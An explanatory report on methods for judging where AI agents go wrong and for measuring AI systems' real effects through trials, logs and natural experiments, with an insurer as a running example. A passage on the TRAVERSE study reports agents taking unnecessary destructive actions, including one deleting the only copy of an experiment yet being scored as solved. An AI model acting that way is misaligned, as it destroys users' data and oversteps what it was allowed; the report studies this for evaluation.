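*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. The researchers published 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

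After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% in software repair, where failing tests expose errors, but 19% in the terminal tasks. Within each field, agents that noticed the mistake recovered at most two percentage points more often than agents that did not.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In the terminal tasks, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Yet about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. A judge therefore can't rely on the last visible error or the run's final state.

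Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges, though newer and better models are now available. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding the exact first mistake in software repair, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 was best on terminal tasks, at 32.3%. If an answer within three steps of the mistake counts as correct, GPT-5.5 scores 48.7% on software repair and 53.5% on terminal tasks. The best judge reached 63.2% on the biology tasks, but those runs were much shorter and only 38 of them had failed.

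The judges were better at telling whether a run had failed than at finding the step that went wrong, but they made different kinds of errors. On software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. If the insurer compared failure rates from two judges, some of the difference could come from the judges themselves.

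The researchers also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model called Scout to label every step as correct or incorrect. During training, they scored Scout by multiplying the share of correct steps it accepted by the share of wrong steps it caught. Calling every step correct in a failed run therefore scores zero, whereas it would have scored 50% if they had averaged the two shares.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout found the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger judges. They also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, which raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a terminal benchmark and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. These gains show that Scout can identify a good run, which is easier than finding the exact step where a bad one went wrong.

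Looking only at failed runs would miss some of the worst behaviour in the study. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included irreversible destruction, depending on which AI judge did the audit. The annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe steps as correct, so a judge trained to reproduce their labels could learn to overlook such damage.

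About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake. They went wrong gradually, so a judge that must name one step will give a misleading answer. The agent may also not be at fault at all. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) points out that agents also fail benchmark tasks because of ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests or broken environments.

### Whether experts agree

A judge's score also depends on the quality of the labels. To build the benchmark MP-Bench, In and colleagues had three experts independently annotate 289 runs, marking every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked the other 56.1%. Disagreement between experts reached about 60%, partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to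 search the web first, while another might accept it writing code first.

According to In and colleagues, benchmarks with one right answer therefore understate what judges can do. They had each judge read every run three times, ranked the steps by how often the judge flagged them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. Their measure, nDCG, gives the most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted systems and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

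Who&When can mark a reasonable answer as wrong, but this probably doesn't explain most of the judges' errors. MP-Bench's experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which invites more disagreement than asking for the first mistake. TRAVERSE's annotators used a stricter definition and agreed much more on the first mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Even so, GPT-5.5's answers in the software and terminal tasks were almost seven steps away from theirs on average. Matching the MP-Bench experts' ranking also doesn't prove that a judge found the cause, since the experts were reading logs too.

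MP-Bench shows that mixing models can improve a judge without adding readings. Combining one reading each from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-oss-120B scored 0.50 on the hand-crafted systems, compared with 0.44 for three readings by Claude alone. Models from different companies tend to flag different steps, so the insurer would get a more useful list of suspect steps by using several.

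### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid some disputes over labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, the 2026 successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, adds an instruction that makes the agent err at one step, and lets the run continue, so the location of the error is known. TRAVERSE instead contains natural failures, in which the agents made mistakes without being instructed to.

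Judges find planted errors much more easily:

| Method | Right step on Who&When | Right step on *Who&When Pro* text runs |
|---|---|---|
| All at once (GLM-5.2) | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Deng and colleagues' method (GLM-5.2) | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues' trained classifier | 45.4% algorithm-generated, 33.3% hand-crafted | 91.4% |

Clearer labels may explain part of the gap, but planted errors can also leave traces in the text. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this with a classifier that weighs the words in each step separately, so it can't compare a step with earlier ones. On one of the benchmark's agent systems, ALFAgent, the classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. On another, smolagents, the classifier was right in 95.2% of runs when given only the agent's reasoning.

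Finding such an error properly often requires comparing steps. In one run, an agent declared a book ready to be placed before finding it, even though an earlier step had recorded that the book was missing. The classifier identified the error without seeing that earlier step. Xu and Gao can't say whether it detected traces left by planting the error or wording that stated the mistake plainly. Either way, a high score on these runs doesn't show that a judge can follow a chain of events.

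ALFAgent's runs contain an even simpler clue, because the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is right in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two open models on these labels, and both scored almost 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which weren't trained on the labels, fell by at most 9 points.

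Mixing planted and natural errors can hide this weakness. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, a similar word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found more of the planted errors than GPT-4.1 (65.7% against 48.1%) but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). Task type may explain part of this difference, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the failures in agentic tasks were natural. Insurers choosing a judge should still test it on their own natural failures, since a high score on planted ones may not carry over.

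### Turning a verdict into a test

A judge's verdict is best treated as a hypothesis, which an analyst can test by changing the suspected step and rerunning the case. Even an approximate verdict can save many reruns. A failed terminal run in TRAVERSE averages about 35 steps, so rerunning from each step 20 times would take about 700 partial reruns. Testing only the step GPT-5.5 names and the three on either side would take 140, and those seven steps would include the labelled mistake in about half of the failed runs. If none of those changes helps, the analyst can widen the search.

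Reruns can also improve the judges. Chen and colleagues raised their judge's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3% by letting it rerun the system to check the steps it had flagged. *AgenTracer* uses replays and planted faults to label failed runs, then trains a small judge on those labels.

Testing a judge's verdicts matters even when its totals look right. Suppose again that 18 of the insurer's 120 wrong refusals began with a misread field and the other 102 with the language model. A judge correctly blames the reader for 9 of the 18 and the model for 92 of the 102. It wrongly blames the model for the other 9 misread claims and the reader for 10 claims with correct fields. It would therefore attribute 19 refusals to the reader and 101 to the model, which is close to the true totals, but 10 of its 19 verdicts against the reader would be wrong. The insurer could discover this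 by checking the fields on those 19 claims against the invoices, correcting any errors and running the model again. On 10 of the claims, the fields would already be correct and the model would still recommend refusal.

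## Experiments and natural experiments in live systems

A live experiment can show how clerks respond to each system's recommendations. Replays and judges work from records, so they can't show how a clerk would respond to a recommendation that no system made. In the experiment, the insurer randomly assigns each new claim to either the language model or the old rules and lets clerks and policyholders respond as usual. Because the assignment is random, smudged invoices and other complications should be about equally common in both groups, even if nobody records them. The difference in wrong refusals then estimates the model's effect compared with the old rules.

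Without random assignment, a comparison can make the worse option look better. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a less invasive treatment for 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive treatment had the better total only because doctors mostly gave it to patients with small stones, who tend to recover anyway. An insurer could similarly overrate a model if its staff send the model the easy claims.

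### Randomising one component

The insurer can randomise claims, clerks or periods of time:

| What the insurer randomises | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Each new claim goes to the model or the old rules | The same clerks review both systems' refusals |
| Clerks | Each clerk reviews refusals from only one system | There are few clerks, and they differ |
| Time periods | One system, chosen at random, handles all claims for a week | Backlogs and habits carry over into the next week |

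Online retailers often randomise by customer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments at a large shopping platform, each of which added generative AI to one process and left prices and other inputs unchanged. In one, either AI agents or outsourced workers helped sellers contest chargebacks, which are payments that customers ask their banks to reverse. The platform's analysts found that the AI raised the success rate by 15%. There were only three to five workers, who used templates for most cases, so the AI's advantage might have been smaller against a fully staffed team. The largest gain in sales, 16.3%, came from a chatbot, but customers in the control group received only an automatic message that no customer service was available.

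Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, randomised clinicians instead. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert for serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, where the model checked the notes and logged its alerts without showing them to the clinicians.

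Shadow mode let Penda count how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better than those who couldn't. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The results from the main study period therefore reflect the tool, the coaching and the comparisons together, and a clinic that installed only the software might see less benefit.

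Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that the study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later trial at 16 of Penda's clinics, in which experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. According to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that clinicians made better decisions but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly.

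The trial had 9,691 patients. If the groups were about the same size, a rough calculation puts the tool's effect on treatment failure between a reduction of 0.4 percentage points and an increase of 0.8. The range would be wider if it allowed for similarities among each clinician's patients. A modest benefit is still possible, but the reduction in errors doesn't establish one.

### How many claims a trial needs

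Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates of wrong refusal under the two systems. Suppose the insurer tests at the 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of valid claims it needs in each group is about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For rates of 1.2% and 0.9%, $n$ is about 18,100 per group. The two groups together need 36,200 valid claims, which would take 3.6 months to collect at 10,000 a month. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. If the model's rate were 1.05%, half as far from the old rules' 0.9%, the trial would last 13.5 months.

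The insurer might prefer to use the model for most claims and keep a holdback group, a small random share of cases that stays on the baseline after launch. With a 10% holdback, detecting the difference between 1.2% and 0.9% would take about nine months, because so few wrong refusals occur in the smaller group. A permanent holdback can still be worthwhile because it also shows whether the model's effect changes over time.

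Randomising clerks usually requires more claims, because decisions by the same clerk tend to be similar. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of claims per clerk and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clerks. With 500 claims per clerk, a $\rho$ of just 0.002 doubles the required sample. Adding clerks therefore helps more than adding claims for the same clerks.

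Shadow runs can shorten a trial by letting the insurer concentrate on claims where the two systems' recommendations differ. The insurer would run both systems on every claim but act on only one recommendation, chosen at random. In the earlier replay example, the model newly harmed 70 people a month and spared 40. If these 110 people were among 250 with valid claims on which the systems disagreed, the refusal rates for those claims would be 28% under the model and 16% under the other system. The trial would need only about 180 such claims per group, which would take about a month and a half. This assumes that the choice of system doesn't affect how clerks handle the remaining claims.

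The insurer also has to find out which refusals were wrong. Experienced staff could audit refusals from both groups without knowing which system recommended them. This would be better than counting successful appeals, which would be easy but could favour a model that gives more convincing reasons for refusal, because fewer people would appeal.

### When one group affects the other

These calculations assume that the treatment of one claim does not affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference.

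Clerks may have raised their overturn rate from 55% to 60% partly by learning from the model's written reasons. If the same clerks review refusals from both systems during a trial, they may apply what they learn to both groups. They would then also catch more of the old rules' errors, so the trial would measure the direct effect of +40 instead of the total effect of +30. To estimate the total effect, the insurer would have to keep some clerks from seeing the model's reasons.

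A shared queue can hide harm caused by the model. If the model recommends many more refusals, clerks have less time for each one, including those from the old rules. Wrong refusals then rise in both groups, so the difference between them misses much of the harm. Shared budgets have a similar effect. If the insurer pays for a fixed number of outside inspections each month, a model that requests more of them leaves fewer for the control group.

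Staff shortages can also make a large trial less informative than a small one. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, use the example of Keheala, a programme in Kenya that reminds tuberculosis patients to take their medicine and has support workers contact those who stop. In their queueing model, recruiting more patients without hiring more workers eventually lengthens waits, which reduces the programme's average effect. The trial's statistical power therefore rises at first and then falls as more patients join. They recommend reporting service levels alongside any estimated effect. An insurer that tests its model on 5% of claims, with plenty of clerks available, could find a benefit that disappears when the model handles every claim.

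The usual remedy for interference is to randomise larger units, such as whole teams with their own queues and budgets, but this leaves fewer units to compare. Some systems can't be divided cleanly. Bottou and colleagues, who studied the system that places advertisements on Bing, could easily split users into groups, but each auction involves several advertisers, and they think it is probably impossible to control for both at once. Fang and colleagues expected little interference because, by their estimate, customers who received the AI and bought something made up less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers. A trial that small avoids most spillovers, but it can't measure the ones that would occur at full scale.

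### The ICML 2026 peer-review trial

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a large trial of language models inside a process that people control. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for reviewers: a conservative one that banned language models, and a permissive one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

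Authors accepted either policy for 16,877 papers. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these, about 10%, to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one.

| Outcome | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

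Only the difference in average length was statistically significant. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, also rated reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher in quality, perhaps partly because they were longer.

Papers under the permissive policy could still have some reviewers who were working under the ban, which would make the two groups more alike. The organisers therefore also randomised 1,920 reviewers. For the 940 papers with reviewers under both policies, Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Any effect of the permissive policy on these reviewers' average scores was very small.

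The trial estimates the effect of assigning a policy, not the effect of using a language model. In a survey after the review process ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Assignment and actual use can also differ in other settings where people can ignore the AI or use it in unapproved ways, such as when courts give judges risk scores.

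If the policy affected scores only by changing whether reviewers used a model, an analyst could estimate the effect of use by dividing the policy's effect by the change in use, but the size of that change is uncertain. In the survey, use was 69 percentage points higher under the permissive policy, although many respondents had chosen their own policy. Among the randomised reviewers, an AI-text detector classified 48.2% of reviews as fully human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a gap of 13 percentage points. Dividing by 69% would widen the confidence interval to about ±0.1 score points, while dividing by 13% would widen it to more than ±0.5. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the choice between these two policies barely affected scores, but much weaker evidence about how using a model affects them.

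The policy's effect is the more useful number for a conference choosing a policy, because the organisers can set rules but can't control exactly what reviewers do. The same is true for the insurer when it gives clerks a tool they may ignore.

### Reusing logged decisions

A randomised log can answer questions that nobody had in mind when the experiment began. Bottou and colleagues ask what would have happened if a different model had made the choices in the log. The insurer would record the details of each case $x_i$, the action $a_i$, the probability $P$ with which the system chose that action, and the outcome $y_i$. To estimate the average outcome under a new way of choosing, $P^*$, the analyst weights each case by the new probability divided by the old one:

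$$\hat{Y}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{P^*(a_i\mid x_i)}{P(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose the insurer sends a random 80% of claims to the old rules and the other 20% to the model. The rules do better on photographed invoices and the model does better on digital ones, as in the earlier example. The insurer wants to know what would happen if it sent all photographed invoices to the rules and all digital ones to the model.

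| System and invoice type | Wrong refusals in the log | New probability ÷ old | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, photographed | 16 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 20 |
| Rules, digital | 56 | 0 ÷ 0.8 = 0 | 0 |
| Model, photographed | 16 | 0 ÷ 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
| Model, digital | 8 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 40 |
| Total | 96 | | 60 |

The estimate is 60 wrong refusals a month, fewer than the 90 under the rules alone or the 120 under the model alone. It is uncertain because 40 of the 60 come from eight refusals. The standard error is about 15, which gives a 95% range of roughly 30 to 90, so the insurer should collect more data before changing the routing.

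The log already contains the clerks' decisions, so reweighting, unlike replay, doesn't require the analyst to reproduce them. But it assumes that clerks and policyholders would behave the same way under the new routing. Bottou and colleagues make a similar assumption when they leave out users' and advertisers' reactions.

A test of the method used 22 million pages of Bing results. For each page, Bing randomly adjusted the minimum score an advertisement needed to appear in a prominent position. The method used these pages to estimate what would happen if the minimum were about 18% lower, and the estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages where Bing had actually lowered it. The estimates became much less certain for changes well outside the range Bing had tried.

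Rare actions cause the most trouble because they receive very large weights. Bottou and colleagues drop cases whose weights exceed a limit, then calculate how much the dropped cases could have changed the result. When the old system never took an action, that action's probability is 0 and the formula would require dividing by zero. For example, if the old rules refuse every claim above a certain amount, the log contains no paid claims of that size, so even a very long log provides no evidence of what paying them would do.

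*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) confirms that existing methods fail badly when the old system always makes the same choice in the same situation. Its solution relies on the natural randomness of users' clicks, and an insurer has no obvious equivalent. Adding some randomness to the system's choices in advance is simpler. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which probabilities would make later estimates most accurate, and considers how much worse off the system's users would be in the meantime. The insurer could randomly choose between two acceptable systems or give some randomly selected claims an extra review, but it shouldn't refuse valid claims at random to collect data.

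Reweighting is harder when the action is a whole passage of text, because the analyst needs the probability of the entire passage under both models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the reliability of this calculation depends on details of the provider's interface. The insurer can avoid the problem by randomly assigning claims to systems and recording the probability of each assignment.

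Replay and a small experiment can also work together. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, use replay to generate what each model would have produced, and a randomised experiment to learn how people respond to such outputs. If $r(x,M)$ is the average outcome in the experiment for case $x$ and output $M$, the value of model $a$ on that case is

$$q(x,a)=E_{M\sim p_a(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,M)\bigr],$$

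where $p_a$ is the distribution of outputs that the model produces when replayed. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, these two sources are enough. Ordinary logs can then make the estimate more precise, but they aren't needed to remove the bias.

One of those assumptions is that a model affects the outcome only through its output. This would be false if clerks trusted one system more than another and so treated identical recommendations differently. Hiding the system's name from clerks during the experiment would help, but the results would then apply to a process in which clerks don't know which system they are checking. The method also requires the experiment to include outputs like those the replayed model produces. It covers only single responses, not long exchanges between a model and a person.

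### Thresholds as natural experiments

When nobody has run a trial, an analyst can look for a natural experiment, which is a threshold, rollout or fault that assigns cases to different treatment almost as if at random. Suppose an insurer has clerks review only refusals of claims for $500 or more. Claims for $495 and $505 should be very similar, so a sharp difference in their outcomes would probably be due to the review. This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if policyholders know about the threshold and can adjust their claims precisely to fall on one side of it.

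*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used a threshold to study a system that warns schools which students may not graduate. The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of students it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students just above and just below the cut-off for a high-risk label. The system estimates each student's probability of graduating on time, adds a margin of about 0.03, and assigns the label if the result is below 0.785. Students with results of 0.784 and 0.786 have nearly the same predicted risk, but schools are supposed to give priority to the first. The comparison covered 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, all in districts that logged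 in to the system at least once a year.

The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and the moderate-risk label by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the study found no clear effect, but they also include gains that would matter a great deal to schools. The estimates apply only to students near the cut-offs and may not capture benefits for students at much higher risk.

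The study also shows why the baseline matters. Perdomo and colleagues built a second model that used only information about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual records. They argue that help would do about as much good for either group, so individual scores would add little compared with directing resources to struggling schools. But targeting schools could miss struggling students in successful ones.

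### When alerts repeat

The threshold method becomes unreliable when a system scores the same person repeatedly. Hospitals do this to detect patients who are getting worse, and alert staff whenever a score crosses the threshold. An analyst might compare patients whose highest scores were just above and just below the threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how this comparison can make a helpful alert look harmful.

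Suppose a patient's first score is just above the threshold, so staff receive an alert and begin treatment. Without treatment, the patient would have become much sicker and had a far higher second score. Because treatment lowers the second score, the first remains the highest, and the analyst places the patient just above the threshold. That group then includes people who were likely to become very ill, while patients just below the threshold had low scores throughout. In one of Hait's examples, treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points, but comparing the two groups shows an increase of 1 point.

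A larger sample or a narrower range around the threshold doesn't solve this, because the two groups still differ. Analysts often check for an unusual jump in the number of people at the threshold, but this check can miss the problem if alerts raise some later scores and lower others.

Hait's alternative uses only the first score, which staff record before any alert. Some patients who start below the threshold will receive an alert later, so the analyst divides the difference in outcomes at the threshold by the difference in the share of patients treated. In the example, patients just above the threshold have a 2-point lower risk and are 50 points more likely to receive treatment, so the estimated effect is −2 ÷ 0.5, or −4 points. The estimate is correct only if early and late treatment work equally well. An insurer that rescores a claim after each new document could face the same problem,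 because an early alert might prompt a clerk to request the documents that change the later score.

Even a sound threshold comparison can miss the effect of having a threshold at all. In *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026) examine a programme in Malawi that paid students about $10 if they finished in the top 15% on an exam. Comparing students near the cut-off suggested that receiving the money improved their later test scores. But the programme also had a randomised control group that was offered no award, which let them estimate how the target itself affected students. That effect was negative and more than twice as large as the gain from receiving the money, so the programme's overall effect was negative. The target may have discouraged students who thought they couldn't reach it. Similarly, comparing claims on either side of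 the $500 line wouldn't show whether clerks take less care with every claim because they expect someone else to catch the mistakes.

### Rollouts, version changes and outages

Organisations often introduce a model in one office at a time. Suppose the insurer's northern office starts using it in March and its southern office in June. Between February and April, wrong refusals rise from 0.9% to 1.3% in the north and from 0.9% to 1.0% in the south. If the south shows what would have happened in the north anyway, the model's effect is the difference between the two changes:

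$$(1.3-0.9)-(1.0-0.9)=0.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The main assumption is that the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the model. Similar trends in earlier months make this more plausible but can't prove it. The assumption would be poor if managers chose the north first because its refusals were already rising, or if southern clerks changed their habits to prepare for June.

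Once both offices use the model, the north is no longer a reliable comparison for the south. If northern clerks are still getting better at checking the model's recommendations, their improvement will make the model look worse in the south than it is. Analysts should compare each office with offices that haven't yet switched. If the insurer can randomize the order of the rollout, the comparison becomes an experiment.

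Comparing outcomes before and after a version change can help show the new version's effect relative to the old one. This is often weak evidence because every claim switches at once, so a storm or a change in policy terms that week could explain the difference. The insurer can solve this by randomly keeping some claims on the old version for a few months, if the supplier still offers it. Some suppliers may update a model without notice. Running the same test claims every day would help the insurer spot such an update, but it should look for a lasting shift because a hosted model's answers ordinarily vary.

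During an outage, the insurer might send claims to the old rules until the model recovers. This comparison is useful only if the outage is unrelated to the kind of claims arriving. It would mislead if a storm both overloaded the servers and brought in unusually complicated claims, or if staff held the difficult claims until the model returned. Outages are also usually too short. The insurer receives about 330 valid claims a day, of which the old rules would wrongly refuse about three. Even with unlimited data on the model, the insurer would need several weeks of outages to detect the difference between wrongful refusal rates of 0.9% and 1.2%.

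## When a human reviewer stands between the model and the outcome

A live trial measures the combined effect of a model and the people who review its output. The insurer also needs to know what the reviewers contribute, because their behaviour can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations that the clerks overturn falls from 60% to 40%. Wrong refusals then rise from 120 to 180 a month, although the model still makes 300 errors in 10,000 recommendations.

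This change doesn't affect the model's error rate, but it raises the clerks' agreement rate, which a manager might mistake for an improvement in the model. Suppose the model also correctly recommends refusing 2,700 invalid claims a month, and clerks uphold all of those refusals. If clerks catch 60% of the wrong refusals, they overturn 180 of the 3,000 recommended refusals and agree with 94%. If they catch 40%, they overturn 120 and agree with 96%.

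Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### Agreement without influence

A clerk who upholds a refusal may be following the model or may have reached the same conclusion independently. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) separates what a person would decide without a recommendation from whether a recommendation would change that decision. It assumes that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action. A recommendation to refuse therefore changes the decision only when the clerk would otherwise have paid.

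Suppose the clerks and the model together refused 120 valid claims, and clerks working alone would have refused 40 of those. The model then made the difference in the other 80. It also prevented 20 refusals that clerks alone would have made, so its net effect is still +60 refusals.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested several recommendation algorithms in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best results came from an algorithm designed for people who follow advice only when they are uncertain. Participants who used it did better than unassisted participants and better than any of the algorithms alone. The most accurate recommender may therefore not lead to the best decisions.

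### The Dane County bail trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how often a judge can agree with a recommendation they have not seen. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

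Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They could calculate the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not receive it. The percentages below are calculated from their reported counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
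| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about 30% of cases and was usually more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. If seeing it never led the judge to decide against it, it changed about one decision in 18. It also had a larger effect on which people had to pay bail than on how many did.

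Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge made wrong decisions overall, set unnecessary bail, or released someone who then committed a new crime.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision wrong if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, or requires bail from someone who would not have committed one after release on a signature bond. The second kind of error is hard to count because once the judge has required bail, nobody can see what the person would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank has the same problem with rejected loan applicants, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

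Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the change in these errors without knowing how many there are. Let $z$ be 1 if the judge sees the recommendation and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{00}(z)$ be the share of people whom the judge releases and who commit no crime, and $p_{01}(z)$ the share who must pay bail but would have committed no crime if released. Together they make up everyone who would commit no crime after release. Random assignment makes that total the same in both groups on average, so

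$$p_{00}(1)+p_{01}(1)=p_{00}(0)+p_{01}(0),$$

and therefore

$$p_{01}(1)-p_{01}(0)=p_{00}(0)-p_{00}(1).$$

An analyst can observe the right-hand side because it contains only people whom the judge released. Suppose each group had 1,000 people and the judge released 750 from each. Without the recommendation, 190 of those released committed a crime and 560 did not. With it, 180 did and 570 did not. Because 10 more harmless people went free, 10 fewer must have faced unnecessary bail. There were also 10 fewer releases that ended in crime, so the judge made 20 fewer wrong decisions in total. The analyst still can't tell whether unnecessary bail decisions fell from 250 to 240 or from 10 to 0.

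This calculation assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's choice between bail and release. The assumption would fail if the judge told a defendant about a high risk score and the defendant behaved differently because of it. It could also fail if the recommendation led the judge to order closer monitoring, a decision that Ben-Michael and colleagues leave out of their analysis. The insurer would have a similar problem if it copied the model's written reasons into refusal letters and those reasons discouraged appeals.

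The formula never made the decision alone in the trial, so its performance can only be placed within a range. Even so, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Their results clearly favour the judge if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, and are inconclusive below that ratio.

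### From decisions to outcomes

The 1,891 cases were interim data, about 40% of those in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, access to the assessment cut the share released on a signature bond from 58% to 45%. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of all cases with the assessment and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

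Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations: the scores were poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people, and bail itself rarely affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave after release on a signature bond but not after paying bail. If the recommendation changed 5.6% of decisions and 5% of the people affected responded to bail, it would have changed the outcome for about three in every 1,000 people. Some of those changes would have cancelled out, since the recommendation made some decisions harsher and others more lenient.

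More accurate decisions might not have prevented much crime either. Ben-Michael and colleagues count requiring bail from someone who would commit a crime as correct, even if that person would pay and then commit it.

In another trial, outcomes improved even though staff did not follow the scores mechanically. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) studied teams in a Colorado county that decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children.

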